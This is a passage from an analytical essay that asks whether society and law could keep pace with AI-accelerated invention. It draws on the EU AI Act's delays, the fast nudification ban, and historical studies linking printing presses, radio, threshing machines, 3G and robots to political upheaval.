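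But changed expectations do not mean that the number of jobs has changed. Departments usually advertise in the autumn for jobs that start a year later, so even a sharp cut in hiring would hardly show yet. One respondent worried that universities would buy a professor $2,000 of AI use instead of paying $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Another said that nobody with authority over degrees, hiring, journals or funding was providing leadership. A third proposed that supervisors keep small problems for their students even when ChatGPT could solve them, because that is how students learn. These requests for new rules suggest that few departments had made any by early October. A doctorate takes about five years, so most students who will graduate before 2030 began under the old expectations.

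The Clay Institute has not decided who, if anyone, should get the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules were written before AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This delay is weak evidence about AI, since the institute also took until 2010 to award Perelman his prize.

### How far the case carries

Mathematics supports the premise that AI can multiply the rate of invention, at least where a computer can check the result. It also gives some support to the premise that slow institutions need not hold inventions back, since progress sped up while journals, degree programmes and prize committees carried on much as before.

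The case of mathematics fits much less well with the premise that fast inventions leave institutions and habits alone. It should have been an easy case for that premise, since theorems have little direct effect on anyone outside the field. Yet people in the profession rethought their careers within months, and this could change departments without anyone passing a rule. If even a quarter of the students who say they are less likely to stay do leave, departments in the 2030s will be short of people who would otherwise have taught there. Such a shortage would fit the weak form of the picture.

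The case doesn't support much more than this. AI's big results in mathematics began only in May 2026, so their effects have had less than a year to appear. The profession is also small, and few outsiders have money at stake in how it runs. arXiv could impose its limit overnight because it needed no vote and faced no court or industry lobby, so its speed is poor evidence about how a legislature would cope.

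Encryption is the main exception, because banks and governments rely on mathematical problems staying hard to solve. AIAIAI.FYI lists reports that Anthropic's models found weaknesses in codes meant to withstand quantum computers, and that a new Cryptography Incident Review Group met at MIT in November to discuss them. It also lists, as a rumour, a Washington Post report that technology firms are hurrying to upgrade their encryption after warnings from the US National Security Agency about an unpublished AI discovery.

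## Why law runs behind technology

arXiv announced its limit on submissions and applied it the same day. A legislature can rarely do that. Many lawyers think this matters more every year, and they call it the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the law and regulation meant to govern it. If they are right, the premise that institutions keep to human speed has good support, at least for law.

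The boldest version is the business writer Larry Downes's "law of disruption", which holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) discusses this law. In *The Laws of Disruption*, Downes describes people who post music files and click through licence agreements without being sure whether this is legal.

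In 2011, the law professor Gary Marchant made the more modest claim that new technologies were arriving ever faster while legislatures were deadlocked and agencies were taking longer to write rules. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for older ones, and others have no real oversight.

Marchant's version is easier to test. Downes compares technological change with legal change, which can't be counted the way transistors can. If the gap had doubled every two years since he first proposed his law in 1998, it would now be about 16,000 times as wide, yet courts still try internet fraud under general fraud laws.

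The pacing problem is narrower than cultural lag, a term the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in 1922. Ogburn meant the delay between a material change, such as a new machine, and the adjustment of customs, beliefs and institutions to it. His main example was workplace accidents. Dangerous factory machinery was common in the United States by about 1870, but injured workers still had to sue their employers, and most states passed compensation laws only after 1910. Ogburn's idea also covers families and moral habits, where even prompt legislation could do little about the delay.

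The Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge more than speed. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects. By the time people know them, they have built their work and habits around the technology, which makes it hard to change. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face this dilemma, because in the early years it wouldn't know what to pass.

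### Where the time goes

Some of the delay comes from finding out what is happening and what existing law already covers. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing undressed images of real people. At a hearing on 26 January, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to act against Grok and pushed for a ban on such apps, according to Andrews in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. On 11 March, more than six weeks after the hearing, the Commission publicly confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making these images, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

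Legislatures also work to calendars. A bill in the US Congress dies if it has not passed by the end of a two-year term, and its supporters have to start again. In the EU, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt the same text. After a law passes, American agencies generally have to publish a draft of the detailed rules, invite comments and respond to them. They also write long justifications because they expect someone to sue.

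Courts can be even slower. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court refused to issue an emergency order, so the collider could start before the court reached a full decision, which a spokesperson said could take several years.

Some of the law's slowness is deliberate. Bencini (2014), in *What Does Moore's Law Mean For the Rest of Society?*, complains that American law moves very slowly because judges must respect earlier rulings, but also explains that this lets people do business with strangers, since they know in advance how a court will treat their contracts. Similarly, comment periods let the people who will live under a rule point out its mistakes. Making law faster would mean giving up some of these protections.

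### The EU's AI Act

Most of these delays affected the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared nineteen months later, so Parliament and the Council had to add some during negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal.

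Even then, companies did not have to obey all of it. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In 2026 the EU moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. (It didn't roll back anything already in force, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out.)

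In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, European Union lawmakers explained the postponement by saying that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Arba Kokalari, one of the two MEPs in charge of the amendment, presented it as a choice. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, she is quoted as saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and promising less red tape. So the postponement was partly a political choice and partly a failure to get ready in time, and only the failure is evidence that law can't keep up.

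The EU almost acted too late to postpone its high-risk AI duties. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the amendment postponing them appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before they were due to start. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been 13 August. Lawmakers shortened the wait to three days so that the postponement would take effect before the duties did.

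Other parts of the Act started on time. On 2 August 2026, regulators began enforcing it and chatbots had to start telling users they were dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, and about half of that time will have come after the Act entered into force. The standards and the national offices have taken as long as the legislation, although complaints about slow law usually concern parliaments. When AI and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the EU's duties for AI that sorts job applications were more than a year away.

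The delay will also have lasting effects. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. AI companies change their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives a firm with an old system for screening job applicants a reason not to change it.

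### A ban in ten and a half months

The EU moved much faster on one part of the same amendment, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reports that on 15 January, after the backlash against Grok, 57 MEPs called for a ban. The Council added a ban to its negotiating position on 10 March, and Parliament did the same the next day. Two parliamentary committees approved it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews (2026). Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May, and the ban applied from 2 December.

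| | High-risk duties | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, or MEPs' call | April 2021 | January 2026 |
| Law in force | August 2024 | July 2026 |
| Rules apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2026 |
| Total time | 6 years 7 months, or 7 years 3 months | 10½ months |

The ban was narrow, and hardly anyone was going to defend the apps in public. The timing also helped. The Commission had proposed the wider amendment in November 2025, so a bill was already moving through both institutions, with an August deadline that most lawmakers wanted to meet. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block that bill unless it included the ban. The AI Act, which had taken more than three years, already contained a list of forbidden practices and a system of fines, so lawmakers only had to add to the list. Without that Act, the ban would probably have taken much longer than ten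 months.

The ban also looks faster because the count starts with a scandal. Lawmakers acted quickly after it, but the technology had already been around for years. An app called DeepNude was digitally undressing women in photographs in 2019. Counting from then, the EU took more than seven years to ban the practice, about as long as the high-risk duties for medical devices will have taken since 2021.

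Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that, on the morning the ban began to apply, people in Germany and Italy could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites. Mantzarlis and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

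It is too soon to judge the ban after one morning. The Commission had already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, and companies that break the law risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. But the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban were still open for comments until January 2027. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland has a large part in enforcement because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, and its AI Office was five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

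Delays at national authorities were also one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The EU wrote one set of rules slowly and the other quickly, and both times some of the offices meant to enforce them weren't ready.

Collingridge's dilemma also applies here. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Even if a regulator blocks a website, nobody can recall the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

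### A three-year law at ten times the speed

All of this happened before the fast period that Amodei expects. If progress were ten times faster, a law that takes three years would span thirty years of progress at the ordinary pace. The first of the EU's high-risk duties would span 66 years. Even the nudification ban, the EU's fastest recent work on AI, would span almost nine years, which is more than its slowest work spans at the ordinary pace.

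AI could help write the laws, but most of the delay would remain. Suppose research and drafting take one of the three years, and AI does them ten times as fast. The law still takes 2.1 years, during which technology makes 21 years of ordinary progress. The other two years go to consulting, bargaining and voting, which people have to do themselves if the decision is to be theirs.

These calculations treat law as a response to invention, but legislatures mostly respond to inventions already in use. If a new machine takes fifteen years to spread, a law that takes three years to pass can still arrive in time. Anything that works through a web browser can spread much faster, which leaves legislatures much less time to act.

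MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, which compresses the century after 1925 into a decade, is largely about decisions. In it, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. A Soviet captain wrongly thinks that war has begun, and his fellow officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

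The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he believed their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" if they had had to decide within 24 hours. If he was right, time to deliberate can change what people decide. This is probably the best argument for keeping some of the law's slowness.

Institutions also speed up in this version of history. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the EU all appear in less than eight months, and 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. They expect worse decisions because technology would speed up and people wouldn't. Their other version, in which everyone sleeps through most of the day, illustrates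 this difference.

The most vivid examples therefore prove less than they seem to. Kennedy's 20 minutes come from shrinking everything, including the time Soviet ships needed to cross the Atlantic. If research alone had sped up, the crisis might still have lasted thirteen days. But the time between crises, when governments make most of their rules, would have been shorter or at least would have included far more new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the missile crisis and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty almost six years after it. At ten times the speed, nearly sixty years' worth of weapons research would have been done before they signed the treaty.

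### Law also shapes technology

Several scholars think "lag" is the wrong word. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues that societies make their technology and their law together, so neither simply follows the other. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University objects to treating technology as an outside force that law can only react to. She studies how lawyers and legislators come to categorize a new technology.

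They have plenty of evidence. In 1996 Congress protected American websites from most liability for what their users post, and the big social networks grew up under that protection. The nudification ban may have similar effects on design. It covers general image generators as well as apps made for the purpose, if such images are a foreseeable result and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering its output. A company that wants to sell an image generator in the EU may have to build it differently from the start.

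The Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses breaks the supposed lag into more specific problems. A new activity may need its own rule. It may be unclear how an old rule applies, or the old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may no longer exist. Often none of these problems comes up. For example, using a chatbot to swindle pensioners is already fraud, so no new law is needed.

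These objections are strongest against Downes's version, which treats technology and law as separate things with separate speeds. They are also a good reason not to assume that every invention needs a new law. But even if they are right, the waits are just as long. More than ten months passed between the MEPs' call and the ban, whatever one calls that period, and more would have changed in that time if technology had moved faster.

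If anything, Jasanoff's argument makes slow law more worrying. If early rules shape what people build, several years without rules do too, because companies and customers settle on designs that lawmakers then have to work around.

### Laws that are easier to change

Lawmakers have several ways to make law adapt more quickly, often called adaptive regulation. One is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces lawmakers to revisit the law, though not necessarily to examine it closely. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, most of them surveillance powers, to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because Congress failed to agree on another renewal. If technology advanced ten times faster, a law with a five-year sunset would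 come up for review only once in what would ordinarily be fifty years of progress. Shorter sunsets would require more frequent reviews, which legislatures don't have time for.

The AI Act has a milder version of this, which requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. The requirement didn't help much with nudification apps, which the Commission left out of its November 2025 proposal. The Council and Parliament added a ban on them after the Grok scandal.

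A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on general sale. Officials can see what a system does while it is still easy to change, which makes the sandbox a sensible partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can set up an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

But sandboxes can't reveal effects that appear only when millions of people use a product. Participation is also voluntary, so a nudification site probably wouldn't apply. For those sites, Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators a full view of how the sites process images, or a legal way to test them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

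Delegated powers probably save the most time. A legislature passes a general law and lets officials update some of the details without a new act. The Commission can add new uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, for example, although a new ban still has to go through Parliament and the Council. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to decide where other EU laws already protect people equally well, so that companies can skip some of the AI Act's duties. The Commission has to consult experts and finish by 2 August 2027, about a year after the regulation entered into force. A year is much better than three, but if progress were ten times faster, a year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the ordinary rate.

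The Commission could go faster if it used AI to draft rules and cut consultation from months to days, but it would lose much of the benefit of consulting anyone. Delegation also shifts power to officials. If a parliament revised its AI law every five years and left the updates to officials, and technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, the officials would deal with fifty years' worth of new technology between revisions. The parliament would still meet and vote, but officials would make most of the important decisions.

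## When fast technological change unsettled politics

A society can live with late laws, as the EU has with its AI Act, but it would look much less familiar if fast change brought down governments or turned many voters against them. In the 1960s, two American social scientists argued that rapid change tends to do this, contrary to the assumption then common in Washington that economic growth would make poor countries peaceful.

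### Why growth might cause trouble

The economist Mancur Olson, in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), thought that rapid growth could destabilise politics. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay that borrows Olson's title, explains his argument. Rapid growth moves people into cities and new trades, which weakens their ties to their old families, castes and guilds. Some of these people gain and others lose, and both groups can cause unrest. A newly rich manufacturer lacks the status and political power that landowners still have, while a ruined weaver has little left to lose. In a city, both can organise more easily and pick up new ideas faster.

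Olson also thought that rapid growth could make most poor people poorer for a time. A country that invests heavily has less left to consume, and prices may rise faster than wages. The gains may also go to very few people. Suppose nine workers earn 100 each and their employer earns 200. A new machine then cuts each worker's pay to 90 and raises the employer's income to 500. Average income rises by 19%, but nine of the ten people earn 10% less. A country that has never had mass unemployment probably has no system for helping these workers.

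Olson called it absurd to explain instability by growth alone. He noted that even if every period of rapid growth had been unstable, something else might have caused the instability each time. Some of his evidence was poor. For example, he cited a rise in the Communist vote in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, when the Communists controlled the elections.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), borrowed much of Olson's list but put the main cause elsewhere. He blamed the coups and revolts in Asia, Africa and Latin America after the Second World War on a mismatch of speeds. New groups were entering politics quickly, while parties, legislatures and civil services developed slowly. He summarised the mechanism in three fractions:

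social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation means that people move to cities, learn to read and hear about other ways of living, so they want more. If the economy grows as fast as their wants, they have little to be frustrated about. Otherwise, those who can find a better job or move somewhere better often do, and the rest turn to politics. Strong institutions can absorb their demands, but where institutions are weak, riots and coups follow.

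Nobody can measure frustration precisely enough to calculate Huntington's fractions, but they show what should calm a country down. Economic growth should help, and Amodei's dream of 20% a year for poor countries would reduce frustration if ordinary people got enough of it. But AI that took over the jobs people hoped to move into would increase political participation, because politics would be the only way left to get ahead. Huntington's theory therefore doesn't predict that fast technology always causes disorder.

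Huntington tried to avoid calling governments strong simply because they had survived. He judged institutions partly on their age, how often they had changed leaders peacefully and whether they had outlived their original purpose. Even so, it is hard to tell beforehand which governments are strong. EBSCO's *Huntington Examines Processes of Change in Developing Countries* notes that he, like nearly all analysts of the time, took Islam in Iran for a mostly conservative force. The shah had built his modernising state around a loyal army, but its loyalty began to break down in 1978 and he lost power within months.

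### What the country figures can and can't tell

Huntington had statistics on both arguments. Across 67 countries, the speed of change in things like schooling, literacy and urbanisation correlated at about 0.65 with political instability, which is high for social science. The figures for economic growth are much less favourable to Olson. None of the seven fastest-growing countries in a sample of 53 had as many as ten deaths per million people from domestic political violence between 1950 and 1962, while five of the six slowest-growing did. Among poorer countries alone, growth and violence were almost unrelated.

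Riots and coups also frighten off investors, so slow growth may be a result of violence as well as a cause of it. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the two effects.

Huntington cites an estimate by the political scientist Karl Deutsch that the main indicators of social mobilisation changed by about 0.1% a year in the modernising countries of the nineteenth century and by about 1% a year, ten times as fast, in those of the twentieth. In the two decades after the Second World War, 17 of the 20 Latin American countries had successful coups. This is probably the closest thing in the older literature to a test of a tenfold speed-up, and it went badly. But the indicators measure literacy and the growth of cities, not invention. Many of the Asian and African countries had also just become independent, often with borders that colonial governments had drawn, and the Cold War powers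 were arming their factions.

### New ways to spread ideas

Economists have since found better ways to separate cause from coincidence. They compare places that got a technology with similar places that didn't, and they look for an instrument, which is something that influenced where the technology went but had no other connection with politics.

Johann Gutenberg invented the printing press in Mainz around 1450. The early printers were his assistants and partners, and they kept the method secret, so presses spread outward from the city. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether it had a press. It estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The working-paper version (Rubin 2012) estimated larger effects at earlier dates, with 52 points by 1530 and 44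 by 1560.

These large numbers depend on the instrument. When Rubin compared cities without it, allowing for their size, location and other features, a press made no clear difference by 1530 and a difference of only 9 points by 1560 and 11 by 1600. He thinks this comparison understates the effect because printers favored university towns and the seats of bishops, where the Church was strong. That is plausible, but the larger estimates hold only if being near Mainz made no other difference to a city's religion. In one alternative calculation, the effect for 1600 disappeared.

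Who controlled the presses also mattered. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a column on research covering more than 190 cities and towns, reports that places with more printing firms before the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even after accounting for how much they had printed earlier. Presumably a bishop could put pressure on one printer more easily than on several.

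German radio is the clearest case, because what it broadcast changed while the technology stayed the same. Until 1929 the stations mostly broadcast music, lectures and other cultural programmes. The government then added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues worked out how strong the signal was in each place and compared the results of five elections.

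While the Weimar government ran the radio, the Nazi vote grew less in places that could receive it. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, it grew more in those places. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. They call these effects modest but important. Hitler was already chancellor when the Nazis took control of radio, so it didn't put him in office, and the Depression and street violence clearly did much of the damage. Later, anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in places with little history of anti-Semitism.

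Mobile internet has had a similarly mixed effect. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) uses Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, when 3G networks first let many people browse the web and watch videos on their phones. Regions got coverage at different times. The paper uses lightning as an instrument for coverage, because lightning damages equipment and slows network construction.

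In the average region, 39% of people gained access to mobile internet over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from 51%. Guriev and colleagues found this fall only where the government didn't censor the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose. At least part of the effect came from people learning true things about their rulers, though the researchers couldn't tell from the data how much came from false stories.

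A loss of 2.5 points is small, but the effect on European elections was larger. The spread of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 points, which is more than the winning margin in many elections. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

The press, radio and mobile internet all affected politics, but the direction of the effect depended on who controlled the message and how much the government had to hide. We can't infer either from a forecast that AI will advance tenfold. If a few companies or governments decide what most people's AI systems tell them about politics, the German case seems the more worrying precedent.

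### Machines that take work

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began attacking threshing machines. Over the next two years, this grew into the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents, including arson and machine-breaking, across 45 counties. People called them the Swing riots after Captain Swing, the made-up leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of the machines and matched those mentions to 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without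 one.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. With this method, they estimated that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, compared with 0.4 in the simpler calculation.

The larger figure may be too high because the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, about one in nine. If the records missed machines elsewhere at the same rate, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and the effect of each was closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

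Other causes contributed, including a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Machines seem to have had much less effect where workers had other ways to make a living. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the effect was only about a third as large, presumably because people could leave for factory jobs. It was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on smaller groups of parishes.

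The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which redistributed seats and gave more men the vote. Other researchers have linked the Act to fear of the riots. The riots may also have slowed technology. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. If so, a society upset by inventions can delay them, and two of the picture's premises fail together.

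More recent automation has been linked to changes in how people vote. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, because someone who lost a factory job may now drive a van. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done in the pre-automation labour market, and combined this with how easily robots could do that work and how fast the country was adopting them. People who were more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more.

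An earlier paper on the same subject, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, since a country's own politics should have little influence on factories abroad. It also found that people exposed to automation were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that automation is one cause among many. He suspects that the reaction took a right-wing form partly because unions had declined.

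The researchers are fairly hopeful about remedies. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to do well, so in principle there is money to compensate those who lose out. Voth told the American Economic Association that good welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

This advice is sensible, but it causes a problem for the picture of fast technology in a slow society. If compensation prevents unrest and legislatures take years to agree on it, the unrest may come first. Amodei himself has warned of civil unrest. Existing unemployment insurance would help at once, because it pays out without a new law. But most schemes are for people who expect to find another job within months, and they would need to change if whole occupations disappeared.

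### Countries that changed quickly and held together

Japan after 1868 is the usual example of a country that modernised quickly without collapsing. The Meiji government abolished the feudal domains in 1871, decreed universal primary schooling and opened the country's first railway in 1872, and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it replaced the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, with government bonds. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the new conscript army defeated them within months. By 1890 Japan had a constitution and an elected parliament, though only about 1% of the population could vote.

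The Meiji leaders built the army, the schools and the ministries before they let many people into politics, which is the order Huntington would have recommended. They also paid some compensation to those who lost out and kept the ancient office of emperor at the head of the state. But Japan's institutions were not moving at their usual speed, and the country counts as a case without collapse only if one starts after the fall of the previous government, the Tokugawa shogunate. The shogunate had ruled for more than 250 years and fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American steam warships in 1853.

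South Korea's growth was even faster and its politics were rougher. Huntington reports that literacy rose from under 20% in 1945 to over 60% in the early 1960s, and that in 1960 Seoul's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could employ. Students brought down the president that year, and General Park Chung-hee seized power the next. Earlier governments had given many tenant farmers their own land. Park's government controlled the banks and steered loans to exporters, whose factories employed people leaving the countryside. It also suppressed unions and jailed opponents. After Park's assassination in 1979, the army took over again and killed protesters in Gwangju. In 1987, huge demonstrations forced free presidential elections.

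Korea had a revolution, two military takeovers and a change to democracy in 27 years. This was political upheaval but not collapse, because the state survived and the economy kept growing.

Post-war Japan and West Germany are better examples of rapid growth with calm politics. The American Interest attributes the calm to clear and widely accepted rules. It gives much the same explanation for Victorian Britain, where Olson had credited the slow pace of change. If it is right, good institutions can cope with fast change. But the Allies had largely imposed the rules in Japan and West Germany after defeating them in 1945, and both countries grew largely by catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. These cases are good evidence that a society can survive fast change, but much weaker evidence that it can do so with the institutions it started with.

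### The quiet cases

This history is skewed because people remember revolutions. Towns that got a printing press and stayed Catholic get less attention, as do the political consequences of the washing machine. A list of technologies that unsettled politics will look impressive if it isn't compared with a list of those that didn't.

Careful studies solve only part of this problem. Rubin's comparison includes cities that never had a press, and Caprettini and Voth's includes the 86% of parishes that had no riot. Even among parishes with a recorded machine, almost three quarters had no riot. These studies therefore account for the quiet places within each episode, but economists chose to study the Reformation and the rise of the Nazis because those were dramatic. Their results can't show how often a technology as important as the press leads to such upheaval. Caprettini and Voth call unrest from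 technological unemployment rare so far, and they contrast threshing with the more gradual replacement of telephone operators and secretaries.

Even listing the most important technologies first, and only then looking at the next fifty years of politics, would not show whether they caused upheaval. Almost any fifty years of European history contain a war or a revolution, so a technology would seem to have caused upheaval whether or not it had.

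But rarity is only partly reassuring. The American Interest compares the problem to the Comet, the first passenger jet. It flew safely most of the time, so engineers who relied on the average would have missed the crashes. If one country in fifty reacts to fast change as Germany did after 1929, there is more reason to worry about that country than about the average one.

### Long calm and sudden breaks

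In the dramatic cases at least, political change did not arrive evenly:

| Technology | First use | Start of the break | Years between | Speed of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | about 1450 | 1517 | 67 | About a third of German-speaking cities Protestant by 1530 |
| Threshing machine | 1786 | 1830 | 44 | 514 attacks on machines in the rest of 1830 |
| German radio | 1923 | 1933 | 10 | All parties but the Nazis outlawed by that summer |

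The technology was only one cause each time, and three hand-picked cases can't show that the gaps are getting shorter. But they do suggest that politics may be slow only in quiet periods. Someone in 1510 who measured how quickly German cities had changed their religion over the previous sixty years would have got a rate of roughly zero, and a forecast based on that rate would have been badly wrong about the next twenty years.

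If that is right, a forecast that politics will keep its usual pace for ten years is partly a bet that no break will come in that time. The odds depend on what causes breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 2% chance of a break in any ordinary year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 18%. But if the risk depends on how much technology changes rather than how many years pass, ten years at ten times the usual speed carry the risk of a hundred ordinary years, which is about 87%.

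Faster technological change can probably speed up politics only in part, because some causes of political change keep their own pace. The Swing riots would not have happened without threshing machines, but they also followed a bad harvest, and harvests come once a year however fast inventors work. Elections also follow the calendar, and a generation that takes a new technology for granted needs years to grow up.

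There is surprisingly little evidence that faster change causes more trouble. The studies of presses, threshing machines, radio, phones and robots mainly compare places with more of a technology to places with less. They show that technology can unsettle politics, but not whether faster change unsettles it more. Guriev and colleagues come closest to testing speed, because they also looked separately at regions where 3G coverage jumped sharply. Confidence in government fell there by about as much as their main estimate implied, so a sudden arrival doesn't seem to have done extra damage. Huntington's correlation does involve speed, but other causes could explain it.

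### Why the numbers don't scale to ten

Multiplying any of these effects by ten would be a mistake. By that arithmetic, ten technologies like 3G in one decade would cut confidence in government by 25 points, from 51% to 26%. But the people whose confidence the second technology would have shaken may already have lost it because of the first. Governments might also respond by becoming less corrupt, which would reverse the effect in a few countries.

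The estimates could just as easily be too low. A comparison between regions leaves out any effect they share. If a video of a corrupt minister angers people in a city with 3G, and they tell relatives in a village without it, both places lose confidence and the difference between them shrinks.

Farm workers near a factory town could leave, and fewer of them rioted. AI that took over many kinds of work at once would leave people with fewer other jobs to move to. In this respect, powerful AI seems more like the threshing machine than the automatic telephone exchange. The threshing machine removed a large part of a whole class's income and created few skilled jobs. But AI might also bring faster growth than any society in these studies had, and a government with 20% more to spend each year could afford to be generous to people who lost out.

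Governments may also get new ways to keep order. The shah fell partly because his soldiers stopped obeying him, and the English government in 1830 also depended on men who could have refused orders. A government whose surveillance and weapons ran on AI would depend on far fewer people. Its politics could change completely even if there were no riots.

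## How technology changes family life and culture

Society would stay familiar only if people also went on marrying, raising children and judging each other's behaviour much as they do now. Changes in these habits are easy to overlook because they seldom cause riots, but economists have measured several of them, often with the same methods they used to study printing presses and threshing machines.

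### The pill and the age of marriage

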